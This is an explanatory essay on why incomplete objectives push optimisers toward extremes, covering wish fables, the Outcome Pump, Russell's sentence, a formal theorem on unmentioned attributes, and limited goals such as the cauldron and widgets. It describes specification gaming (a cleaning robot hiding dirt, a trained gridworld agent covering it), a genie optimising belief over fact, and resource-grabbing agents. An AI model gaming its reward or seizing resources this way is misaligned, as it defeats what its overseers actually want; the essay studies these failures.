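# Why incomplete objectives lead powerful optimisers to extreme behaviour

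## Wishes granted literally, and the terms of reward design

Designers usually tell an artificial intelligence (AI) system what to bring about by giving it an objective, a rule that scores the results of its behaviour. The system then searches, by planning or by training, for behaviour that scores well. The objective nearly always leaves out something that people care about, because nobody can list everything that matters before the system starts work. A weak system does little harm as a result, but a powerful one may find ways of scoring highly that its designers never considered, some of which ruin the things that the objective left out. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, call this problem misspecification, reward hacking or the King Midas problem, among other names.

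Stories about wishes described something like the problem of incomplete objectives long before there were computers, and since at least 1960 scientists have used them to explain what may go wrong with machines. Different things go wrong in different stories, and the differences matter when someone designs a reward, but scientists tend to cite the stories together as though they all had the same moral.

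### What goes wrong in the stories

In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), a boy waits for his master to leave, then uses a spell he has overheard to make a broom fetch bathwater from the river. The broom fills the tub and then every basin, but the boy has forgotten the word that would turn it back into an ordinary broom. He splits it with a hatchet, both halves go for water, and only the returning master can end the flood. The boy's command didn't specify how much water was enough, and he had no way to stop the work once it had begun. In the German, he commands only that water pour out for the bath in a rich, full gush. Richard Stokes's English translation obscures the missing limit by having the water "fill the bath", which sounds like a task with an end.

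King Midas, offered any reward by the god of wine, asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He is delighted as twigs, stones and ears of wheat turn, until he sits down to eat. The bread hardens in his hand and the wine runs into his mouth as liquid gold. He begs the god to take the gift back, and the god does. In modern retellings, such as the one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Midas also turns his daughter to gold, though she does not appear in the classical version. In both versions, Midas gets all the gold he asked for but loses other things that he valued more and had not thought to mention.

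The first wish in *The Monkey's Paw* (Jacobs, 1902) is far more modest. A retired soldier gives Mr White a dried paw that grants three wishes, and at his son Herbert's suggestion Mr White asks for £200. The next day a man from Herbert's employer comes to say that Herbert has died in the firm's machinery. The firm admits no liability but offers the parents £200 in compensation. The wish had a definite limit, and the paw granted exactly that amount, but by a means Mr White would never have accepted. Ten days after the death, which left Herbert's body recognisable only by its clothing, Mr White wishes him alive again. Something knocks, and Mr White makes his third wish before his wife can open the door. Jacobs never states what that wish was, or what stood outside.

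The cruelty in this tale is deliberate, because a holy man put the spell on the paw to teach people that they interfere with fate to their sorrow. That intent does not carry over to machines. A mechanism that had to produce £200 and was indifferent to Herbert would have no special reason to kill him for it; the money might have come from a forgotten debtor instead. The fable is therefore poor evidence about machines, and anyone who wants to use it needs a further argument that indifference is enough to cause the harm.

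### From fable to argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early version of that argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a lecture of the previous December, Wiener (1960) first disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that used past games to adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was markedly better than its programmer.

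Much of the rest of Wiener's argument concerns speed. A machine may finish its work long before anyone understands how it is doing it, so nobody knows when to switch it off. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Had the sorcerer's apprentice needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. Builders could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

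Wiener's conclusion has a condition that people often omit when they quote it. He wrote that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". An owner can live with a badly programmed bottle factory if he checks the warehouse every Friday and can correct production.

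Wiener was less careful with the stories themselves. He described the magic in them as "literal-minded", but he included the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who frees a genie and learns that it has vowed to destroy him. That genie is an enemy and doesn't misread a wish, so the story illustrates a different fear, that machines will turn on their makers.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote a famous checkers program, tried to dispel this second fear in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel was right about the will, but a subsidiary intention correctly derived from a badly stated one is enough to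 make the bottle factory go wrong. The two fears continued to appear together. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opened with both the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky, 1984) that when we let a servant choose the means, our exposure to accidents grows with the range of methods we leave open. If a broom can only carry water, for example, the damage it can do is limited to flooding the house.

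### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replaced the servant with a device that has no mind or wishes of its own. The Outcome Pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so people live through only the futures that aren't reset. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. The user calls this set of probabilities the "future function".

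Now the user, in a wheelchair, is outside a burning building with their elderly mother inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the pump identify the rest of her body as whatever is joined to them, and defines the future function by her distance from the centre of the building. The further away she is, the smaller the chance of a reset. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre.

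The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to rule out futures that the user would regret. Any future in which the user presses it will almost certainly reset. But the button rules out only futures in which the user presses it, and as the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and makes pressing it impossible.

The result depends heavily on how steeply the function rises with distance, as an example not in the essay shows. Suppose that without the pump there is a 1 in 100 chance that a fire crew carries the mother to a point 30 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an explosion throws her to a point 100 metres from it. If the user had asked only that she be outside, both futures would be equally likely to escape a reset, and the rescue would remain 100 times likelier than the explosion. If instead the chance of escaping a reset rises tenfold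 with every ten metres, the extra 70 metres multiply the explosion's odds relative to the rescue by ten million, making it 100,000 times likelier. This happens because the function keeps rewarding greater distance and takes nothing else into account.

Asking only that she be outside would not have been safe either. Yudkowsky's user tries forbidding futures in which the building's materials scatter over a large volume, and the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new prohibition leaves another route open. The user wants her alive, unburned and not terrified. The user would reluctantly accept the family dog's death to save her, but would not trade another person's life for hers, and has no ready answer if that person is a convicted murderer. A human rescuer needs none of this spelled out, because blowing up the house would never occur to them. Yudkowsky concluded,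 "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The story illustrates this claim about how much information a safe objective must contain, but does not prove it.

It is also a claim about what a system has to *want*. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky objected that readers were citing the essay as a prediction that very intelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He wrote that he had meant no such thing and that the example does not contain an AI. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a system that understands the request escapes the problem.

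### Russell's sentence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most compact version of the argument in November 2014. He was responding to an invitation from the website Edge to comment on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that fear of superhuman machines had become a kind of religion, and that the real danger lay in physical devices such as cheap killer drones, whoever or whatever was steering them.

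In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell located the danger in the ability to make high-quality decisions, not in "spooky emergent consciousness". Quality here means the expected score of an action on an objective that a human has presumably specified. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He identified this with the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

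Suppose a delivery van's objective is to arrive as early as possible, with no term for fuel, comfort or the safety of pedestrians. The plan that scores best runs the van at full throttle wherever the road allows, which pushes fuel use to its maximum even though nobody asked for that. The word "often" in Russell's sentence matters because some variables missing from the objective have no effect on it. The colour of the driver's hat, for example, has no bearing on when the van arrives, so the optimiser has no reason to change it. Russell asserts the tendency in his comment without proving it, and the next section shows when it holds.

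A version of the closing phrase had appeared in Russell's own university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). A footnote there warned that "you often get what you ask for" and gave the example of a cleaning agent measured by the dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning. Two decades later, Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, reported that Russell was calling this the King Midas problem. Conn also gives the example of a domestic robot that finds no meat in the house and cooks the owner's cat to make a high-protein dinner.

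### One cleaning robot and the words for what it does

The dirt-loving agent from the 1995 footnote is a useful example for defining the terms. Suppose a flat contains 100 grams of dust, and a robot can pick up 50 grams an hour during an eight-hour shift. Its designers reward it for each gram it collects.

A **state** is a description of the relevant facts at one moment, such as where the dust lies, where the robot is and how full its bag is. A **reward function** is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, which the system is built or trained to make large. For this robot, the number is grams of dust collected. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. A **policy** is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. An **optimal policy** is one that no other policy beats on the given reward function, so it can still behave badly if the reward function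 is poorly chosen.

The **true objective** is what the designer or user wants, everything considered, whether or not anyone could write it down. For the people in the flat, it includes a clean floor, quiet evenings, a modest electricity bill and an unbroken vase. An **attribute** is any measurable aspect of the world that matters to the true objective. The **proxy objective** is the simpler objective that the system gets instead, in this case dust collected. An **unmentioned attribute** is any attribute that the proxy objective leaves out.

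Three policies show how much the choice of reward can change behaviour. Assume that emptying the bag takes no time and pushing all the dust under the rug takes an hour.

| Policy | Dust collected | Hours the floor sensor reads "clean" | Hours the flat is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 100 g | 6 | 6 |
| Clean, empty the bag on the floor, clean again | 400 g | 0 | 0 |
| Push the dust under the rug | 0 g | 7 | 0 |

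A different policy wins in each column. Russell and Norvig used the policy in the second row to make the old footnote's point in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of their textbook. They recommended rewarding the agent for what one wants in the environment, such as one point for each clean square at each moment. That reward removes the advantage of the robot with the leaky bag, but not that of the robot with the rug if a sensor is the only way to count clean squares.

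During the first two hours the proxy objective and the true one rise together, since all the dust the robot collects comes off the floor for the first time. After that, further reward can come only from dust that the robot has put back. This is **proxy failure**, in which pushing the proxy objective up eventually pushes the true objective down. **Specification gaming**, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. A **side effect**, by contrast, is a change to the world that results from pursuing the objective but that the objective does not mention, such as the robot knocking over a vase on its way to dust that was already there.

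How extreme the behaviour becomes depends on **optimisation pressure**, meaning how hard and how widely the system searches for high scores. A robot that cannot open its own bag, or that follows a fixed routine, will never discover the trick in the second row. Conn pointed out that a Roomba, the household vacuum robot, just runs a procedure its designers expect to work, and will smear a kitten's mess across the carpet as it does so. That is a failure too, but extra computing power would not make it more extreme, because the Roomba is not searching for high scores.

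Finally, the table describes a **closed world**, where all the relevant objects, actions and effects are listed in advance. A real flat, with visitors, cats and a balcony door left open, is an **open world**, where no such list exists.

### Three faults that the stories mix

These terms distinguish faults that Russell's sentence treats as one. Midas's wish leaves out a value, and the apprentice's goal has no limit. The robot with the rug shows a third fault, a measure that it can satisfy without doing what was intended. Each fault needs a different repair. A cap of ten gold objects would help Midas only if his dinner were not among the ten. Herbert White's father wished for a limited sum, and the limit did not save his son. Whether a cap would have saved the apprentice is less obvious than it looks, as the section on limited goals explains. Even a reward function that gave every human value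 its proper weight would fail if the system could produce good readings while the actual outcomes were bad.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built the faulty measure into a small simulation. The world is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The agent can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The reward counts the cells that the sensor does not register as dirty, while the true score, which the agent never receives, counts units of dirt delivered to the bin. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt received the maximum reward of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the policy that vacuumed it up received 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. The reward therefore gave the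 agent practically no reason to vacuum up dirt instead of covering it, and vacuuming took more steps.

Osei then trained a neural network for 500 rounds on the sensor's reward, with small bonuses to help it find its way around. The resulting policy scored 23, used the rug twice and delivered nothing. Since the grid starts with a score of 20, a final 23 implies that a third patch also stopped reading as dirty, presumably because the agent picked it up and never binned it, although Osei's tally for that run records only two. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a gap unprompted. But Osei put the rug there on purpose and trained on a single layout, so it doesn't show how often designers leave such gaps by accident.

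The same fault appears when the measure is somebody's opinion. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) imagines a genie trained to maximise the wisher's *belief* that the wish came true, which it can do without granting the wish. The genie represents reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which a system learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The paper presents the genie as a limiting case, not a description of any deployed system.

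Writers on AI do not always distinguish these faults. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting loopholes to maximise reward without achieving the intended goal, and gives Midas as a parallel. But Midas achieved his intended goal without exploiting a loophole, since he wanted gold and got real gold. His trouble was that his wish left out everything else he wanted. A better sensor would not have fixed that, though it would have helped Osei's robot.

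The Outcome Pump example is forceful partly because it has all three faults at once. The function sets no limit on distance from the building, omits the mother's life, and relies on distance from the centre, which is a poor measure of rescue. Russell's sentence is about the second fault, the omission. He also predicts more than the Midas story requires, that optimisation will often drive what the objective omits to an extreme rather than merely neglect it.

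## How optimisation drives unmentioned attributes to their limits

A machine without the deliberate cruelty of *The Monkey's Paw* can still damage things its objective leaves out, because they compete for resources with whatever the objective rewards. Almost everything people value takes time, money, space, energy or attention to maintain. When a system uses fewer of these resources on an attribute that does not count towards its score, it has more left for one that does.

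People behave this way too. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that counts publications as a proxy for research success. At first the count and the success rise together. But staff have limited time, so eventually they can publish more only by putting less work into each paper, and they end up flooding journals with variations on the same one. Nobody intends to do insignificant work, but significant research takes time that could be spent producing more papers.

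### A model of the competition

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process mathematically. One of the paper's reviewers at the NeurIPS conference (NeurIPS, 2020) welcomed it as a formal version of Russell's sentence about objectives that depend on only *k* of *n* variables.

In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and a state is a list of *L* numbers, one per attribute. Higher is always better, so anything people want less of has to be restated as something they want more of. For example, pollution becomes clean air, and fuel burned becomes fuel left. The true objective gives each state a number, its true utility, which rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.

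The designers cannot write down all *L* attributes, so they give the robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of them. The proxy score rises when any of those *J* attributes increases.

Two kinds of limit constrain the robot. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ, below which it cannot go. A constraint function also measures how much a state demands of the available resources, and a state is feasible only if the function's value there is zero or less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that this function is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up resources and lowering any attribute frees them.

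The robot starts from a feasible state and gradually changes the world, staying within the feasible region, until its proxy score is as high as the limits allow. The model does not specify which route the robot takes.

### Theorem 1

Suppose the process settles down, so that the world converges to some final state. According to Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute then sits at its lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in a few lines, and Neth gives a longer version. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

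1. Suppose the process settles at a state where some unmentioned attribute, *k*, is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower *k* by an amount small enough to keep it above the bound. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on *k*.
3. The constraint function is strictly increasing in *k*, so its value has dropped below zero. Some of the resources are now free.
4. The constraint function is also continuous, so there is room to raise one of the mentioned attributes, *j*, by a small amount without breaking the limit.
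5. The proxy score rises with *j*. The new state is therefore feasible and scores higher than the supposed final one, so the robot had not yet reached the best available score and would not have settled there.

The proof does not use the true utility. As Neth points out, the theorem requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it mentions, but it does not require the same of what people want. Attribute *k* would fall in the same way whether people treasured it or had never thought about it. Within the model, the optimiser's indifference to an attribute is enough to drive it to its lowest feasible value, which is an argument *The Monkey's Paw* could not supply.

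The proof also does not depend on the rate of exchange. If the robot had to give up a thousand units of *k* to gain a millionth of a unit of *j*, the trade would still raise its score.

However, the theorem does not show that the final state is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this state "may not even be suboptimal", and they need a second theorem, discussed in a later section, to show when true utility must fall.

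Another NeurIPS reviewer thought a hasty reader might overestimate the result, because it depends heavily on the "strictly increasing" assumptions. In this reviewer's summary of Theorem 1, an optimal agent will go as far as it can in one direction if doing so always makes more available in the others. That is a fair summary. The logic is simple and sound, but whether lowering a particular attribute frees anything useful is a factual question that has to be settled case by case.

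### A recommender that passes its best state

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what users see on a website. Its designers care about four attributes, which are advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents as the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for A + B.

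In this numerical example, no attribute can go below 0. This floor preserves the theorem's assumption that making an attribute worse frees up budget. A sum of squares rises with each attribute only above zero, so below zero, making diversity worse would use up budget instead. The site starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) with a chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. The table shows one possible route, on which A stays equal to B and C stays equal to D.

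| State (A, B, C, D) | Budget used | Proxy score, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 90 | 6 | 18 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 100 | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first uses up the 10 units of slack in the budget, which makes nobody worse off. After that, it can raise revenue and engagement quality only by reducing diversity and well-being. At first this exchange benefits everybody, and true utility reaches 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state the budget permits. The system continues past this state because the proxy score, which is 10 there, is still rising and nothing in the objective identifies the state as the best one.

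Beyond that point, the exchange loses more true utility than it gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the **sensitivity** of an attribute as the rate at which true utility rises with it, divided by the rate at which it uses up the constraint. In this example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At the start, it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for well-being, so moving a little budget from well-being to revenue gains about twice as much true utility as it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), every sensitivity is 1/10, so the gain and loss cancel. At (7, 7, 1, 1), sensitivity is 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for well-being, so the same transfer loses seven times what it gains. But the proxy gives no weight to diversity or well-being, so the transfer raises the proxy score at every stage. In the last row of the table, the system gives up the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being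 to raise its proxy score by 0.14.

On this route, true utility doesn't fall back to its starting value of 18 until the system has made about 90% of the available proxy gain. A supervisor who compared the site with its original state before then would find it better. Over the last tenth of the gain, true utility falls by almost 4 more points.

Mentioning more attributes helps, but less than one might hope. If the proxy adds up three of the four attributes, the system divides the budget equally among the three and finishes with a true utility of 17.3, still below the 18 it started with. With two it finishes at 14.1, and with one at 10. It makes no difference which attributes the designers choose, because the example treats all four alike. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every pair and found that each one eventually left the site worse off than at the start. (What real recommender systems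 do is an empirical matter for a later section.)

The same arithmetic may explain why designers would have trusted the proxy. Suppose they had looked at two well-run sites with budgets of 64 and 100, each divided evenly. The smaller site would have 4 of everything and the larger would have 5. Revenue and well-being would be perfectly correlated across the two, so revenue would look like an excellent guide to well-being. But the sites differ because one has more to spend. Within either site the budget is fixed, and more revenue eventually means less well-being. Neth notes that, in general, a correlation can disappear under optimisation pressure, and suggests that the squeezing of unmentioned attributes explains why.

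### Corners

In the recommender example, the optimiser divides the budget between the two attributes in the proxy because the squares make each extra unit of an attribute use more of the budget than the last. If every unit used the same amount, the optimiser would no longer have this reason to divide the budget.

With a plain sum in place of the squares, A + B + C + D can be at most 20. If the proxy is 1.01A + B, a unit of revenue always scores slightly more than a unit of engagement quality and uses the same amount of the budget. The system therefore puts the entire budget into revenue and ends at (20, 0, 0, 0). Engagement quality goes to zero even though the objective mentions it. If the designers had written A + 1.01B instead, the system would have ended at (0, 20, 0, 0), so a small change in the weights moves the whole budget from one attribute to another.

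When the objective and all the limits are linear, each unit of an attribute adds a fixed amount to the score and uses a fixed amount of each budget. The feasible region then has flat sides and sharp corners, and if there is a best score, some corner attains it. Suppose the optimiser starts at a point with room to move both ways along some straight line. The score changes at a constant rate along that line, so at least one direction does not lower it, and the optimiser can move that way until it reaches a limit. It can then do the same along the limit, and repeat this until no line has room in both directions. The optimiser is then at a corner, and its score has not fallen at any step.

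With a single budget and a floor under each attribute, every corner of the feasible set has at most one attribute above its floor. The optimiser puts all the budget left after meeting the floors into whichever attribute adds the most score per unit of budget. If two mentioned attributes tie, any division of that budget between them is equally good. An unmentioned attribute adds no score, so it cannot tie with either and stays at its floor.

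The linear example also shows that Theorem 1 alone does not prove that the outcome is harmful. If people valued the plain sum of the four attributes, (20, 0, 0, 0) would be worth 20 to them, the same as (5, 5, 5, 5). The lopsided outcome is bad only if the true objective puts some value on balance.

An optimiser can drive an attribute to its minimum even when the objective mentions it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include everything people care about but get the trade-offs wrong. In one of their examples, the true objective is 2*a* + *b* and the proxy is *a* + 2*b*. Suppose that *a* and *b* are non-negative and can add up to at most 10. The best state for people is then (10, 0), worth 20, but the optimiser chooses (0, 10), worth 10. If the squares of *a* and *b* can add up to at most 100 instead, the optimiser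 chooses about (4.5, 8.9), which is worth 17.9 to people out of a possible 22.4. The same mistake in the weights loses half the possible value in the first case and a fifth in the second because the feasible regions have different shapes.

Cross and colleagues' general result is that any state where no attribute can rise without another falling, however lopsided, is the best one according to some proxy that rises with every attribute. They describe a restaurant run by an agent that has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customers' satisfaction, and whose objective rises with both. For some objectives of this form, the highest score comes from serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. They prove only that such proxies exist, and leave open how often training would produce one. This matters because a designer who has listed every attribute and weighted them roughly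 right may never meet the worst case.

Theorem 1 covers attributes that get no weight. An attribute that gets a little weight can fare better, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) shows this with a model of effort. The model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. The agent has absorbed the designers' real objective to some degree, so its behaviour follows partly that objective and partly the evaluation.

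Suppose quality has two equally important dimensions, only one of which is measured, and that quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation counts for 80% of what drives the agent and the real objective for 20%, the unmeasured dimension gets about 4 of every 100 units of effort, while the designers would have wanted 50. It gets any effort at all because the first bit of effort on a neglected dimension is so productive. Wang and Huang note that when this initial effort is less productive, the agent may abandon some dimensions entirely. If the real objective counted for nothing, as in Theorem 1, the unmeasured dimension would get no effort however productive the first bit was.

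### Why Russell wrote "often"

The assumptions of Theorem 1 rule out exceptions. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) discusses optimisers in general, and its "often" allows for exceptions. They occur when lowering an attribute frees nothing, or when the attribute rises and falls with something the objective rewards.

Changing the colour of the van driver's hat, for example, frees no resources, so the constraint function is flat in that direction and step 3 of the proof fails. But the objective does not include the colour, so the optimiser would still choose the fastest plan if it happened to involve a hat of a different colour.

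Attributes can also share a cause. Wang and Huang observe that careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so evaluators who measure only accuracy will also get some coherence. They expect this to reduce the neglect but not end it, as long as some unmeasured dimensions are imperfectly linked to the measured ones. A shared cause can just as easily make an unmeasured attribute worse. Fertiliser raises a farm's yield but also runs off into the river, so a system that maximises yield will pollute the river even though the pollution doesn't help the crop.

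An optimiser may increase inputs, such as the fuel the van burns, instead of reducing them. This is less of a departure from the theorem than it seems, since the theorem counts only things that people want more of, and burning more fuel leaves less in the tank. But an optimiser increases an input only while more of it helps. The van may arrive with its tank half full, because fuel that the engine cannot burn saves no time. The farm system would stop adding fertiliser at the point where more began to damage the plants. That amount is best for the yield but need not be extreme by any other standard.

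How many unmentioned variables an optimiser leaves alone depends on what it can do. If it can only drive a van, most of the world is irrelevant to it. A system that can buy, build and dismantle things has more ways to turn one resource into another. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, with an agent that cares about the state of some regions and is indifferent to others, but can extract and use resources in any of them. The paper proves that if resources from a region the agent is indifferent to would cover the resources used to extract them, and would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources there.

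Their toy example, the Bit Universe, makes the result easy to check. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, which start as 0000 and 1011. The agent scores a point for each 1 in the first region and nothing for the second. If it leaves the second region alone, it must burn one bit of the first for every bit it flips, so it finishes with 2 points. If it burns the whole second region, it can flip all four bits of the first and finish with 4.

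Giving the second region a small weight in the objective would not save it. If each 1 there were worth a tenth of a point, leaving the region alone would give 2.3 points, well below the 4 from burning it. The region would survive if the first one already read 1111, because the energy would have no use, or if burning bits used more energy than it released.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They replied that an agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt still gains by also collecting it on Earth, unless the extra energy is worth less than the effort of getting it. This is correct for the agent in the model, which always finds the best plan and can always use more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the model may offer little insight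 into which plans a system with limited computing power would actually find.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) expresses a similar reservation about its formal support for the idea that gathering money, energy or computing power serves almost any goal. It calls this support somewhat tenuous because the proof requires resources that make an agent better at achieving any end at all, and real resources only approximate that.

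Even an attribute that does compete for resources may never reach its floor. Theorem 1 describes where the process ends, but Neth stresses that it does not show how long the process takes. The recommender would only have benefited its users if it had stopped halfway. Outside events may also keep an attribute above its floor, or the optimiser may lack the control to push it down. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected to the whole set-up because it implicitly gives the robot the ability to perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers in 2020 built systems for specific jobs and tested each one's objective before relying on it. Neth accepts that lack of control might prevent the worst outcomes, but thinks it unwise to count on this always happening.

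All these results also assume that the system is maximising something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's sentence holds when the system only has to bring a variable to an ordinary value, such as 15 widgets.

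## Why a limited goal can still call for extreme action

The apprentice's command set no limit on the water. If he had asked for one full tub, the broom would have gained nothing by filling the basins as well. But it might still have kept going after filling the tub, because it could never be completely certain that the tub was full.

### One full cauldron

Nate Soares, then head of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the limited command as a program in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He used the version of the story in Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program searches through the available actions, predicts the score after each one, and carries out one with a high predicted score.

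Extra water can't push the score above 1, but the broom doesn't know exactly what each action will lead to, so it ranks actions by expected score. This is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. Here it is 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(empty), which equals P(full), the chance that the cauldron is full. The broom therefore makes this chance as high as it can, and the chance never quite reaches 1.

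| Plan | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain over the plan above |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it once | 99.9% | |
| Fill it and keep checking the level | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Also keep adding water in case of a leak | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| Flood the workshop to above the brim | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |

Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but nothing in the score offsets it, so the broom floods the workshop to gain nine millionths of a point. In the Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, Soares described overflowing the workshop as a great way to be extra confident that the cauldron is full and stays full. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument about an agent that has to make just ten paperclips. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of his book, such an agent always does better by becoming more certain that there are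 ten than by stopping.

Soares gave Mickey a longer list of preferences, with −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and much else. With that list, a gain of nine millionths of a point could not justify a flood. But the large penalty for a death creates a new reason to seek certainty. Reducing the chance of a death from one in a billion to zero would be worth 0.001 points, as much as removing all the doubt that remains after filling the cauldron once. A broom with this objective might lock everyone out of the workshop. Soares noted a similar problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not let a human come to harm. A machine that followed it strictly would keep intervening to remove tiny risks of slight harm.

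How far the agent pursues certainty depends on what else it can do. According to *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. This is a strong condition, and it fails if the agent runs out of precautions that help, as a broom that can only carry water soon would. It may also fail for a computational reason. A program that stores P(full) as a standard 64-bit number can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so it would calculate no gain beyond that point, though it could do a great deal of damage before reaching it.

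### Fifteen widgets, every time

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed that an agent can have the same incentive when its target is an ordinary number. The agent's task is to make 15 widgets, and its reward is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number it makes. Making exactly 15 earns 0, the highest possible reward, while making 13 or 17 earns −4. Late deliveries and broken machines make *v* vary, so the agent again has to choose by expected reward.

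Let E[*v*] be the average number of widgets a plan produces. The error *v* − 15 is then the sum of two parts, (*v* − E[*v*]) and (E[*v*] − 15). Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because deviations above and below the average cancel out. What remains is

E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

where Var(*v*), the variance, is the average squared distance of *v* from its own average.

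A well-run factory that averages 15 widgets makes the second term zero, but it can still improve the first by making its output steadier. If its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2, its expected reward is −4. A plan that controls all the suppliers and also averages 15, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores −0.01, so the agent prefers it. The agent would also rather make 14 widgets every time, for a reward of −1, than average 15 with a standard deviation of 2.

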